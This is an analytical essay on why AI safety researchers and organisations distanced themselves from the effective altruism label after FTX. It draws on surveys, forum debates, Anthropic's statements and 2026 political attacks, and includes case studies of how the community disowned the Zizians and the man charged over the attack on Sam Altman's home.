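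The timing of the decline suggests that FTX was the cause, but 2022 was an unusual baseline. The movement had FTX's money to spend on growth that year, and MacAskill's new book was heavily promoted, so some decline was likely once the money and the promotion ended. However, public interest in AI surged in 2023, which should have brought new visitors.

*Building sustainable momentum*, by the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that the number of people engaging with the Centre's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate decreases in 2023 and 2024. The Centre is assessing its own work, and its figures do not separate returning members from new ones. The movement may therefore have recovered mainly by attracting new people, without regaining those who left.

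Few people connected effective altruism with FTX, mainly because few had heard of effective altruism. In an American survey after the collapse, 233 respondents had heard of it. Only 18 of them (about 8%, or about 1% of everyone surveyed) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when they explained what effective altruism was or where they had first heard of it. The questions were a weak test of reputational damage, since a person can define effective altruism correctly and still think worse of it because of FTX. The survey also took place before Bankman-Fried's trial, which put the story back in the news.

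AI safety researchers deciding whether to mention effective altruism are concerned with a narrower audience than the general public, such as computer scientists, officials and journalists. These people are much more likely than the average American to know about both the movement and the fraud, so public ignorance of the link between the two does not show that researchers who dropped the name were overreacting. In 2023, readers asked whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers or the Bay Area technology industry, but they did not learn of any plan to do so.

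### Do insiders identify less than newcomers?

Some effective altruists believe that the closer people are to the centre of the movement, the less willing they are to call themselves effective altruists. One member raised this on the EA Forum as a puzzle about the "EA-adjacent" and worried that a movement might be in trouble if its core members would not use its name.

There are several possible reasons. People who know a group well also know its quarrels, and small differences can seem important to them. They may have seen its leaders make mistakes. People are often most enthusiastic when they first join. A senior figure also has more to lose from an embarrassing label than a student does.

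The available satisfaction figures support only part of the claim, depending on what "insider" means. Long-standing members are less satisfied than recent ones (6.25 against 7.55), even though the unhappiest veterans have probably left, which should have raised the average for those who remain. But highly engaged members, whatever their year of joining, are more satisfied than less engaged ones (7.33 against 6.83), and they also think it more likely that they will still be involved in three years.

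Satisfaction is a judgement of how well the community is doing, trust is an expectation about how its organisations and leaders will behave, and identification is whether a person sees themselves as part of it. A member can be furious with the leadership because they feel the movement is theirs, and an outside researcher with an Open Philanthropy grant might trust the foundation completely but have no interest in being an effective altruist. Rethink Priorities has compared satisfaction and trust with changes in behaviour and found that both were lower among people who had pulled back, but none of these comparisons includes a question about whether people consider themselves effective altruists.

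The 2024 EA Survey came closer with a new question about how comfortable people felt telling others they were involved in EA. Fifty-three per cent answered above the midpoint of the scale. There is no figure from before FTX, so this cannot show whether the scandal made people more reticent. The question also assumes that respondents are involved, and people who call themselves EA-adjacent might reasonably decide that an "EA Survey" is not meant for them.

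It would be better to start with the LessWrong wording and ask people at AI safety organisations whether they consider themselves members of effective altruism, with "sorta" as an option. Researchers could choose respondents from staff lists rather than through community forums. They could also ask when each person first became involved, how much of their work and social life the community takes up, and whether they would give a journalist the same answer. If insiders do identify less, the share answering "yes" should fall with years of involvement among people with equally close ties to the community. Researchers would then need to follow the same people over time, because veterans who reject the name today may always have rejected it.

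## Case study: distancing from effective altruism after FTX

Surveys show that many effective altruists stopped using the movement's name after FTX collapsed, but the surveys don't show why people avoided the name or with whom. Public statements are more useful for answering these questions because each has a date and an audience.

### November 2022: the first condemnations

William MacAskill responded to the collapse on Twitter on 11 November 2022, the day after the FTX Future Fund's staff resigned. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had committed fraud, they had abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community. He pointed to earlier warnings by leading effective altruists, himself included, against doing harm for a greater good. He also said he was ashamed if the goodwill FTX gained from his ideas had helped it deceive people.

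MacAskill was separating effective altruism from Bankman-Fried. Over the following months, other people began separating themselves from effective altruism, often by calling themselves "EA-adjacent".

Some people had declined the label long before FTX collapsed. A member in Britain recalled that many people doing EA work there, including the writer, would not have called themselves effective altruists before 2020 because they thought of effective altruism as a question. Another had dropped the label after complaining to the movement's leaders about a prominent blogger's politics and receiving what they considered a weak answer. Someone who called themselves EA-adjacent in 2023 might therefore have been reacting to the fraud, or might have been avoiding the label already.

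### A memo from before the collapse

In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel (2023) urged recruiters who cared most about existential risk to talk more about that risk and less about effective altruism. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community, but she was giving her own opinion, not the foundation's policy. She thought that "EAs" and "longtermists" had become awkward names for everyone who shared the goal of reducing that risk, and that they put off people who could contribute a lot.

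Zabel published the post on 2 June 2023, but she explains that she wrote it in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat. That was four months before FTX collapsed, so she was not responding to the scandal. At the time, FTX's money was making a connection with effective altruism more valuable than ever.

Scott Alexander had already made a similar argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, which was online by May 2022. He favoured leading with existential risk because people would then object to the claim that matters most, that everyone may well die soon. A longtermist pitch would instead lead them to argue about whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions in the year 30,000. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had also told effective altruists to simplify their pitch and lead with existential risk.

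Zabel edited the memo lightly before publishing it, and by then she held most of its conclusions more strongly. FTX's collapse may have been one reason, and it probably made her readers more receptive. Her best counterargument to the memo was that she knew few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had joined because of existential risk alone, though this seemed less true in 2023 than in 2022.

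### Barnes's proposal to separate the fields

Later in 2023, Tom Barnes proposed in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that effective altruism and AI safety should become more separate. AI safety would expand among machine-learning researchers, while effective altruism would expand into other causes and grow as a movement in its own right. He called this "rough speculation" and stressed his uncertainty.

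Barnes wanted AI safety to have the independence that global health already had. One commenter estimated that effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, out of nearly $70 billion in health aid worldwide. Someone who works on malaria can leave effective altruism and still belong to a profession. AI safety had developed largely inside the movement, so people who worked on it had given up much more by leaving.

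Several commenters were more worried about effective altruism than about AI safety. One said that people who worked on global health had told them at the movement's conferences that they were no longer sure they belonged there. Organisers of a Boston conference expected only about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and development. Another commenter had met an AI safety fellow who had not known that these conferences covered AI safety, which suggests that the shared name was already keeping some people out.

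One person opposed a separation and replied that the causes should overlap more. They said AI safety researchers had paid little attention to what advanced AI might do to animals, and that people from the animal welfare movement could help.

In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) objected mildly to a different change. In about the six months before the 27 November 2023 post, EA organisations had begun to justify their work by appealing to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) instead of longtermism. Open Philanthropy had renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building". Barnes accepted that the new language might attract more money, but feared that it would lead the community to neglect longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes and to reason less well.

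The two positions are compatible. If AI safety became a separate field, it would have its own members and its own reasons for the work. But renaming a team keeps the same people, possibly with the same reasons, and makes those reasons harder for outsiders to see.

### The OpenAI board crisis

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. By the time he returned, the two members with EA ties, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board. Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had tried to take over or destroy the company.

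Neel Nanda has argued that this is a misunderstanding. He said a board can dismiss a chief executive it considers dishonest without any theory about AI, and that the decision needed the vote of Adam D'Angelo, who as far as he knew was not an effective altruist. Another forum member answered that most of the alleged misconduct concerned safety procedures, and that by the time two senior OpenAI figures went over to Altman's side, everyone was treating the dispute as a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety. Nanda replied that a board member with no interest in safety should also act on such misconduct.

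Nanda's argument about the board's motives is fairly strong, but it made little difference to the reputations of people outside the boardroom. The crisis made effective altruism an identity that others imposed on people. After FTX, an effective altruist might have to explain a connection to someone else's fraud. The board crisis threatened careers in AI more directly, because a colleague or investor might now also wonder whether an effective altruist would put the movement before the company.

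Nobody seems to have measured how common such suspicions were. In a 2025 forum discussion, one person guessed that at most 20% of people in technology had heard of effective altruism and that few of them thought about it much. Nanda thought the share was a fair bit higher among people working on AI in Silicon Valley.

### 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy

In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had been best known for comparing causes. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, the blogger Matt Reardon treats the change as the clearest example of a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety. In his view, they think effective altruism has finished its job by pointing them to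 the right problem.

An organisation can change its cause without changing its identity, however. The head of 80,000 Hours' web programme argued in a personal memo that the organisation should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging readers to join the community, because nobody yet has a reliable method for making AGI go well and the effort needs people who will keep rethinking their plans. People working on this will also face new moral questions, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, and the large sums of money involved will make convenient answers tempting. The web programme's head thought that AI safety researchers outside the EA and rationalist communities were less used to this kind of moral reasoning.

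Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this is weak evidence of distancing because the old name had never mentioned effective altruism. The renaming of one of its teams in 2023 is better evidence, because the new name dropped both "EA" and "longtermism" while the team kept funding many of the same kinds of work.

### Anthropic as a worked example

Anthropic's leaders have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism since at least July 2023, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a New York Times podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

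When Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, about effective altruism in 2025, she replied that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term" (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

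Readers on the EA Forum and Twitter thought this was misleading, and one of them compiled a list of Anthropic's connections:

- Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th.
- Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy and lived in a group house with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025.
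- Early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest donors.
- The three members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company, included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- The co-founders had reportedly pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company.

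Some of these connections are stronger evidence than others. One defender of the interview pointed out that the two pledges were more than ten years old, that many people who aren't effective altruists also give to charity, and that at least one other early signatory had since rejected the movement. The defender also questioned whether another trustee, who runs a global health charity, belonged to the movement just because GiveWell had funded it. The seat held by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism is much harder to dismiss, because it was a current tie between the two institutions.

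Only Daniela Amodei can say whether she identifies with effective altruism. When she said she was not an expert on it, she may have been comparing herself with real experts, such as her husband. But Shultz notes that in 2017 the couple's wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism", so she was familiar with the subject. Her claim that the term was outdated was odd, because the movement's central organisations still used it. Some forum members thought it unfair to quote a wedding website, while others thought that people with so much power over AI should expect it.

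Askell was describing the company rather than herself, and her personal website still displayed her giving pledge, so she does not seem to have been hiding anything about her own life. But someone who knew nothing about Anthropic could have taken her answer to mean that effective altruists were about as common there as at Google.

The most informative reply came from an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee thought the company was much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than EA organisations. The employee felt that the two women's quotations, on their own, gave a "pretty misleading picture", but sympathised with anyone facing a journalist in search of damning remarks. The quotations in the article came to only 44 words, and the exact questions are unknown.

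Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to FTX to distance itself from effective altruism. Some of its harshest critics are effective altruists who think nobody should be racing to build more capable AI. One of them wanted the movement to distance itself from Anthropic by barring the company from its conferences and removing its jobs from the 80,000 Hours website. An executive who disagrees with these critics might sincerely not want to share a label with them.

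### Reardon's argument

Reardon published his explanation of EA-adjacency soon after the Wired interview. He thought people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 were avoiding the name because of FTX, even though most had kept the same beliefs and work. He did not mind if people stopped writing on the EA Forum or described AI safety without mentioning the movement, but he objected to evasive answers to direct questions, since anyone who asks one probably already knows something about the other person's past.

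He considered several causes. People educated in the 2010s might have learned to fear guilt by association. They might have taken bad advice from communications staff. Or they might have privately defined an effective altruist as a ruthless utilitarian, so that they could truthfully deny being one, although their listeners were thinking of people who attend EA conferences.

But he thought the main cause was trauma. Longtime members had watched a student club become a movement with tens of billions of dollars behind it, then saw more than half of the money vanish within days and its best-known donor become a criminal. Because effective altruism was central to their lives, they overestimated how much other people thought about it and blamed it. This would explain why the people with the longest and most obvious connections make some of the least believable denials.

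The American survey did find that the public knew very little about effective altruism's link to FTX. But Reardon's theory also suggests that the most involved people should distance themselves the most, and Rethink Priorities' first survey after the collapse found only that highly engaged members were no less likely than others to do so. "Trauma" is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary fear of losing a job or a grant, because both can produce the same evasive answer.

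Neel Nanda responded to the discussion by saying publicly that he was still an effective altruist. He saw FTX as a reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but not as an argument against trying to work out how to do the most good. Nanda had also been one of those who wanted to leave effective altruism out of the pitch to newcomers, so people can favor omitting a label from recruitment while still identifying with it.

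An AI safety researcher who had become EA-adjacent gave a different reason. The researcher was vegan and grateful to EA donors, but did not believe in moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), utilitarianism, longtermism or caring equally about everyone. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe did not depend on any of these. Reardon wondered whether such explanations were rationalisations of a trend that had begun with Zabel's post. If it did begin there, it began before FTX, which counts against Reardon's own theory.

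Other people distanced themselves from effective altruism because they wanted to sound impartial. One compared effective altruists to New York Yankees fans. If a known Yankees fan predicts that the team will win the World Series, listeners take the prediction less seriously than they would from someone who simply follows baseball. An AI safety researcher might avoid the label "effective altruist" for the same reason when warning about AI.

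A more recent recruit said at a first meetup that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist or a rationalist. They expected listeners to picture someone who reads long blog posts and works in technology, rather than someone who reasons carefully about charity. They had become interested well after the collapse, so trauma from FTX is very unlikely to explain their reluctance. Another commenter said they could not tell their own reasons apart, and suspected that what felt like strategy might be concern for status. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on anyone's explanation, including the more flattering ones.

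### 2026: a label for opponents

In 2025 effective altruists could still reasonably think that almost nobody outside the movement cared about it. By late 2026 it was on the cover of *The Economist* and a regular target of the Trump administration.

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. In the announcement, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reproduced the announcement for effective altruists. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described a narrower disagreement. The company supported all lawful uses of its AI for national security except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

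The attacks became much more frequent in September. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior Trump administration figures had made effective altruism a target that week. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they had obtained, written by one of Trump's political advisers and circulating in the White House. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and named both Amodeis among the people who had built their network, although Dario Amodei had by then been denying membership for three years. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly tie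 Dario Amodei to any of them.

Left-wing critics attacked the movement for different reasons. Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) accused it of giving Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) appeared after Manifund, a fundraising organisation linked to the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, one of those convicted over FTX. The hire caused considerable uproar, so the scandal could still embarrass people four years later.

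Critics also use the EA label to discount what someone says about AI. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon was a longtime believer in AI doom whose EA network had helped to publicise his departure, not a programmer who had suddenly become alarmed. Goertzel accepted that Coxon was sincere and technically very able. He had a fair point that the news should be less surprising, since we learn less from a resignation if the person expected disaster all along, but this does not show that Coxon was wrong about the danger.

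The denials gave Anthropic's critics another reason to distrust the company. The day after its stock market debut in November, Shultz called the Amodeis "full of it" for disowning effective altruism while employing so many newly rich effective altruists. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that all seven co-founders still said they would give away 80% of theirs. The co-founders' pledge is typical of effective altruists, and its value had grown enormously.

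Some people became more attached to the name when it came under attack. After Hegseth's announcement, one forum member wrote that they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work inspired the movement, responded in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) to a Department of War post that favoured "Americanism, not effective altruism". He pointed to the hundreds of thousands of lives that donations guided by GiveWell are expected to save. But he also rejected another label, writing that he was "not an AI doomer".

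### Comparing four explanations

People might distance themselves because they are ashamed, because opponents have made the label costly, because they have changed their minds, or because AI safety no longer needs the movement that nurtured it. These explanations predict different timing and conduct:

| Explanation | When distancing should happen | How people should behave |
|---|---|---|
| Shame by association | Suddenly after November 2022, then less as memories fade | Avoid the label even among friends, and condemn the fraud there too |
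| Political cost | When opponents attack the label, especially after the OpenAI crisis and in 2026 | Avoid it with journalists, officials and investors but keep it among allies |
| Changed beliefs | At different times for different people | Name their disagreements, tell every audience the same thing and admit past involvement |
| A field that outgrew its founders | Gradually, starting before FTX | Leave the movement out of recruitment, with no need to play down its history |

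Zabel's memo and the earlier posts fit the last explanation best, because they were written when the label brought money and prestige. Barnes's proposal also fits, though by then the scandal may have made people more eager to separate the fields. Growth cannot explain why so many people seem to have become EA-adjacent within a few months, and shame was probably a major reason.

The 2025 interview came before the Trump administration's 2026 attacks, so the administration's hostility cannot have caused it. Dario Amodei's 2023 denial came earlier still, before the OpenAI crisis. Opponents of the company had not yet taken up the label in either case, but the Amodeis may have expected it to become damaging, or customers and investors may already have been asking about it.

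A change of beliefs explains the vegan researcher's distancing well, since the researcher named their disagreements and openly thanked the movement. It explains the Wired interview less well. People who have changed their minds can say so, and a field that has outgrown its founders can still acknowledge them. Only shame and fear of political harm give someone a reason to play down the past. There are signs of this in the interview, but two short quotations are not enough to establish a motive.

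A better test would compare what the same person told different audiences at about the same time. Daniela Amodei's wedding website and her Wired interview had different audiences, but they were also eight years apart, so she may simply have changed her mind. The Anthropic employees who identify as effective altruists on the EA Forum are not the same people who spoke to Wired. For now, the evidence suggests that people in AI safety were already moving away from the effective altruist label for practical reasons, that FTX's collapse made the move sudden and awkward, and that political attacks have since given people in AI companies a new reason not to return to it.

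### Does protection of autonomy fit?

MacAskill's first response is a good example of what Gieryn called protection of autonomy. If the fraudsters had abandoned the movement's principles, those principles were not to blame, and the movement could keep running its own affairs.

The comparison with the National Academy of Sciences' report on secrecy is limited, though, because the Academy's panel blamed outsiders. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's most celebrated members and had made his money by following its advice. To exclude him, leaders had to move a boundary that had recently included him, which is closer to expulsion.

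Gieryn's account of boundary work fits AI safety researchers even less well. Nobody accused them of causing the fraud, so they had no blame to shift, only an association to distance themselves from. Gieryn's scientists also kept the name "scientist" and excluded other people from it, whereas people who call themselves EA-adjacent place themselves outside effective altruism without trying to exclude Sam Bankman-Fried from it.

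Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involves autonomy, because the company was resisting outside control. But unlike the Academy's panel, Anthropic accepted some responsibility for what others might do with its work, so it wanted a say in how the Pentagon used it. Hegseth's reference to effective altruism made this look like an ideological demand, whereas Anthropic presented it as two limited exceptions in a contract.

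### The costs of keeping or dropping the name

People who keep the effective altruism label may find that officials won't meet them and that listeners assume their views on AI come from a movement. They also have to answer for beliefs they may not hold, such as those about shrimp. One forum member compared using the label to telling someone who has only ever met Mormons that you are a Christian. For organisations, the label mainly hurts recruitment, since capable people may want to prevent an AI catastrophe without joining a movement.

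People who distance themselves from effective altruism also face drawbacks. Several forum members said the Wired interview made them trust Anthropic less, because a company that evades an easy question might also evade a hard one. Others thought that people who benefit from the movement's money, staff and ideas should be willing to say so. There is also a free-rider problem, since prominent members who disown the label protect their own reputations while making the label more embarrassing for everyone who keeps it.

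Reardon's larger worry in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* is that people will forget why they took up AI safety. In a partly fictionalised account, he describes a retreat of about 25 people, held by a former EA group with a new, neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian or vegan, when he would once have expected 70%, and few had thought much about giving money away. His expectation was high, since fewer than half of the effective altruists in the 2024 EA Survey were vegetarian or vegan, but the share at the retreat was well below the survey's too.

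He also criticises an introductory AI safety course run by BlueDot, whose summary reading covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before it reached what he calls "real risks". He had met graduates of the course who did not seem to know that anyone worried about extinction. A course meant to recruit people to prevent extinction has failed if they finish it without hearing of the risk, though someone who defines AI safety broadly would see nothing wrong with teaching about discrimination.

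Reardon suggested that people could avoid many of these problems by saying plainly, for example, that they had been involved for several years, still sympathised with the core ideas, and saw their present work as separate. This would probably have satisfied most of the Wired interview's critics on the EA Forum, but it would not have satisfied the White House memo's author, who objected even to old connections.

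## Case studies of exclusion: how the community disowned violence

After FTX, effective altruists had to distance themselves from a donor they had celebrated. In two other cases, the authorities connect people at the edges of the community with killings or attempted killings. One involves the Zizians, a small group with rationalist roots, and the other a young man charged with trying to kill Sam Altman. Members excluded some of these people in practice, by warning others about them or banning them, and some symbolically, by announcing that they did not belong. Gamson's study of expulsions raises the question of who these announcements were meant for.

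### The charges against the Zizians

The Zizians take their name from Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, whom authorities describe as the group's leader. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes the members as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and animal rights. LaSota's lawyers say she denies that she and her friends formed a cult and rejects the term "Zizian", so the label is an identity imposed by others.

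The label "Zizian" has had practical consequences. In February 2025 a resident of western Maryland complained about strangers living in box trucks. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), a state trooper told him to Google "Zizians". The trooper later testified that news coverage and the ammunition on the strangers' belts had added to his suspicions. Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank. Blank's lawyer has since argued that the court should not hold him because of the company he was in.

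News reports link six deaths to the group:

| Event | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, California: an attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face charges over the attack. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania: a shooting at a family home | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko has faced murder charges since June 2026. She denies any involvement. |
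| January 2025, California: the killing of Lind | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a charge of killing him. |
| 20 January 2025, Vermont: a shootout after a traffic stop | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. |

"Linked to six deaths" does not mean that the group murdered six people. Two of the dead were members, and a border agent shot one of them, Bauckholt. LaSota is charged with gun, drug, trespassing and obstruction offenses, not with killing anyone.

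In February 2026 all seven defendants were in jail awaiting trial, but later that month *'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) reported that one had got bail. The cases have moved slowly since. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays, 2026) describes a September hearing in Youngblut's case, the first in more than a year, at which the judge complained about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that LaSota would act as her own lawyer in the federal gun case. These reports establish who died and whom prosecutors have charged, but they report no verdict on any of the killings.

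### When rationalists broke with the group

LaSota had moved in rationalist circles in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the relationship had turned hostile by November 2019. That month, police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, during a retreat for its former students. The arrests do not show which side ended the relationship. The authorities allege that LaSota later faked her own death to escape the charges from the protest. The first of the six deaths came about three years after the arrests.

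In February 2023, after the attack on Lind and the deaths of the Zajkos, rationalists circulated a "community alert" about LaSota on LessWrong. The alert was a practical form of exclusion, meant for people who might meet the group or take its members in. Few journalists or officials were paying attention at the time, so fear explains the alert better than Gamson's idea that expulsions are messages to outsiders.

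After the shootings of January 2025, national news organisations began to describe the Zizians as an offshoot of rationalism, which gave the community's disavowals a new audience. Rationalists could truthfully tell reporters that the break between them had come years earlier, but that reply is incomplete because a group can pick up ideas and habits from a community before leaving it.

Some rationalists considered this possibility in public. In August 2025 the magazine Asterisk published an essay in which Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, asked why the community had produced several cults, including the Zizians. Brennan thought that Yudkowsky's Sequences had led some readers to expect too much, including a place in a small elite that would shape humanity's future. The choice of subject suggests that Brennan was not only trying to protect the community's reputation. The essay is closer to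 what Melucci meant by negotiation, since Brennan asks members to change how they treat newcomers and one another.

### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had hit the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Officers allegedly found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say it called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and included an admission that he had tried to kill Altman.

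Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors added charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) gives the possible state penalty as 19 years to life. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the first attack, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

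The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, responded the same day. *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI also condemned it. Many people with no connection to AI safety were delighted. Transformer quotes Instagram users who asked where they could contribute to a bail fund, and compares their reaction to the admiration for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health-insurance executive in 2024.

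### What the protest groups did, and what they announced

Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of both protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him only after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Discord also banned him.

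According to Stop AI, whose account Goldman (2026) relays in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, he introduced himself on the group's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group answered with a firm yes. He stopped posting several months before the attack, so Stop AI did not have to exclude him. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but it may also have kept anyone there from learning what he was thinking.

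The warning was meant for Moreno-Gama. The ban came when he was already in custody, so it had little practical effect and was mainly a signal. In its statement to outsiders, PauseAI responds to commentators who had called him a "PauseAI activist", says he had no role in the group and attended no events, and invites journalists and investigators to get in touch. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, also told Goldman that the server was global and distinct from the channels her group uses to organise.

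Elmore had to worry about how Congress would react, because when the attack happened she was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with its members. A group that asks legislators for a treaty or a law loses a great deal if they associate it with firebombs, much as ILGA did when its opponents associated it with child abuse. Gamson would also expect loud declarations about someone who, like Moreno-Gama, had played almost no part in the group.

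An earlier expulsion is a weaker example of the community disowning violence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the founders of Stop AI, had both been involved in PauseAI. Elmore said she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. The disagreement was about what PauseAI itself should do next. Stop AI later removed both men too. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices.

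Elmore made her decision for practical reasons, but it became a public message in April 2026, when she described it to a reporter who was asking about a different man. Stop AI likewise pointed out in the week of the attack that both founders were no longer in the group. Gamson's theory better explains when groups publicise an expulsion than why they carry it out.

### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

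Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of the protest groups, thinks the community shares responsibility for the attack. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". She argued that when Yudkowsky and others insist that extinction is imminent, anxious young people looking for purpose can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

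Moreno-Gama's writings give this some support. He had written about existential risk on Substack, and a December 2025 message on PauseAI's server read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Transformer describes how someone who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone might decide that burning down one executive's house is the lesser evil.

PauseAI replied that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". This does not refute Weiss-Blatt's argument, which is about the effect of the group's warnings and not whether it wanted an attack, because an organisation that sincerely forbids violence can still frighten someone into it.

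PauseAI's other, more relevant reply is that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument. Moreno-Gama, however, had found both groups. PauseAI can answer that he never got beyond the forum to the protests and petitions that were supposed to help, but nobody knows whether they would have changed his mind.

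Transformer compares AI safety with the climate movement, which has warned of disaster for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening messages reliably produce violence. It is weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt, whose argument holds even if they produce it only rarely. The comparison is imperfect, because a handful of companies with famous leaders build the most advanced AI, and some people expect catastrophe within a few years.

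If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his illness may help explain why he acted when many others who heard the same warnings did not. His fear of AI could still have determined whom he attacked.

The charge fits the Zizians less well. A landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania and a border agent had nothing to do with building AI, so fear of extinction is not an obvious motive for killing them. Brennan's explanation, that ambitious and vulnerable people formed an intense group of their own, does not depend on what anyone predicted about AI.

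Both cases drew attention because of the violence, so they cannot show how often people who believe in existential risk become violent, or whether they do so more often than people in other movements. That would require counting the believers who never hurt anyone and doing the same for other movements. The cases do show that a rule against violence does not restrain everyone who shares a movement's ideas. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such acts on the existence of protest groups, and that ignoring the groups' concerns can cause resentment.

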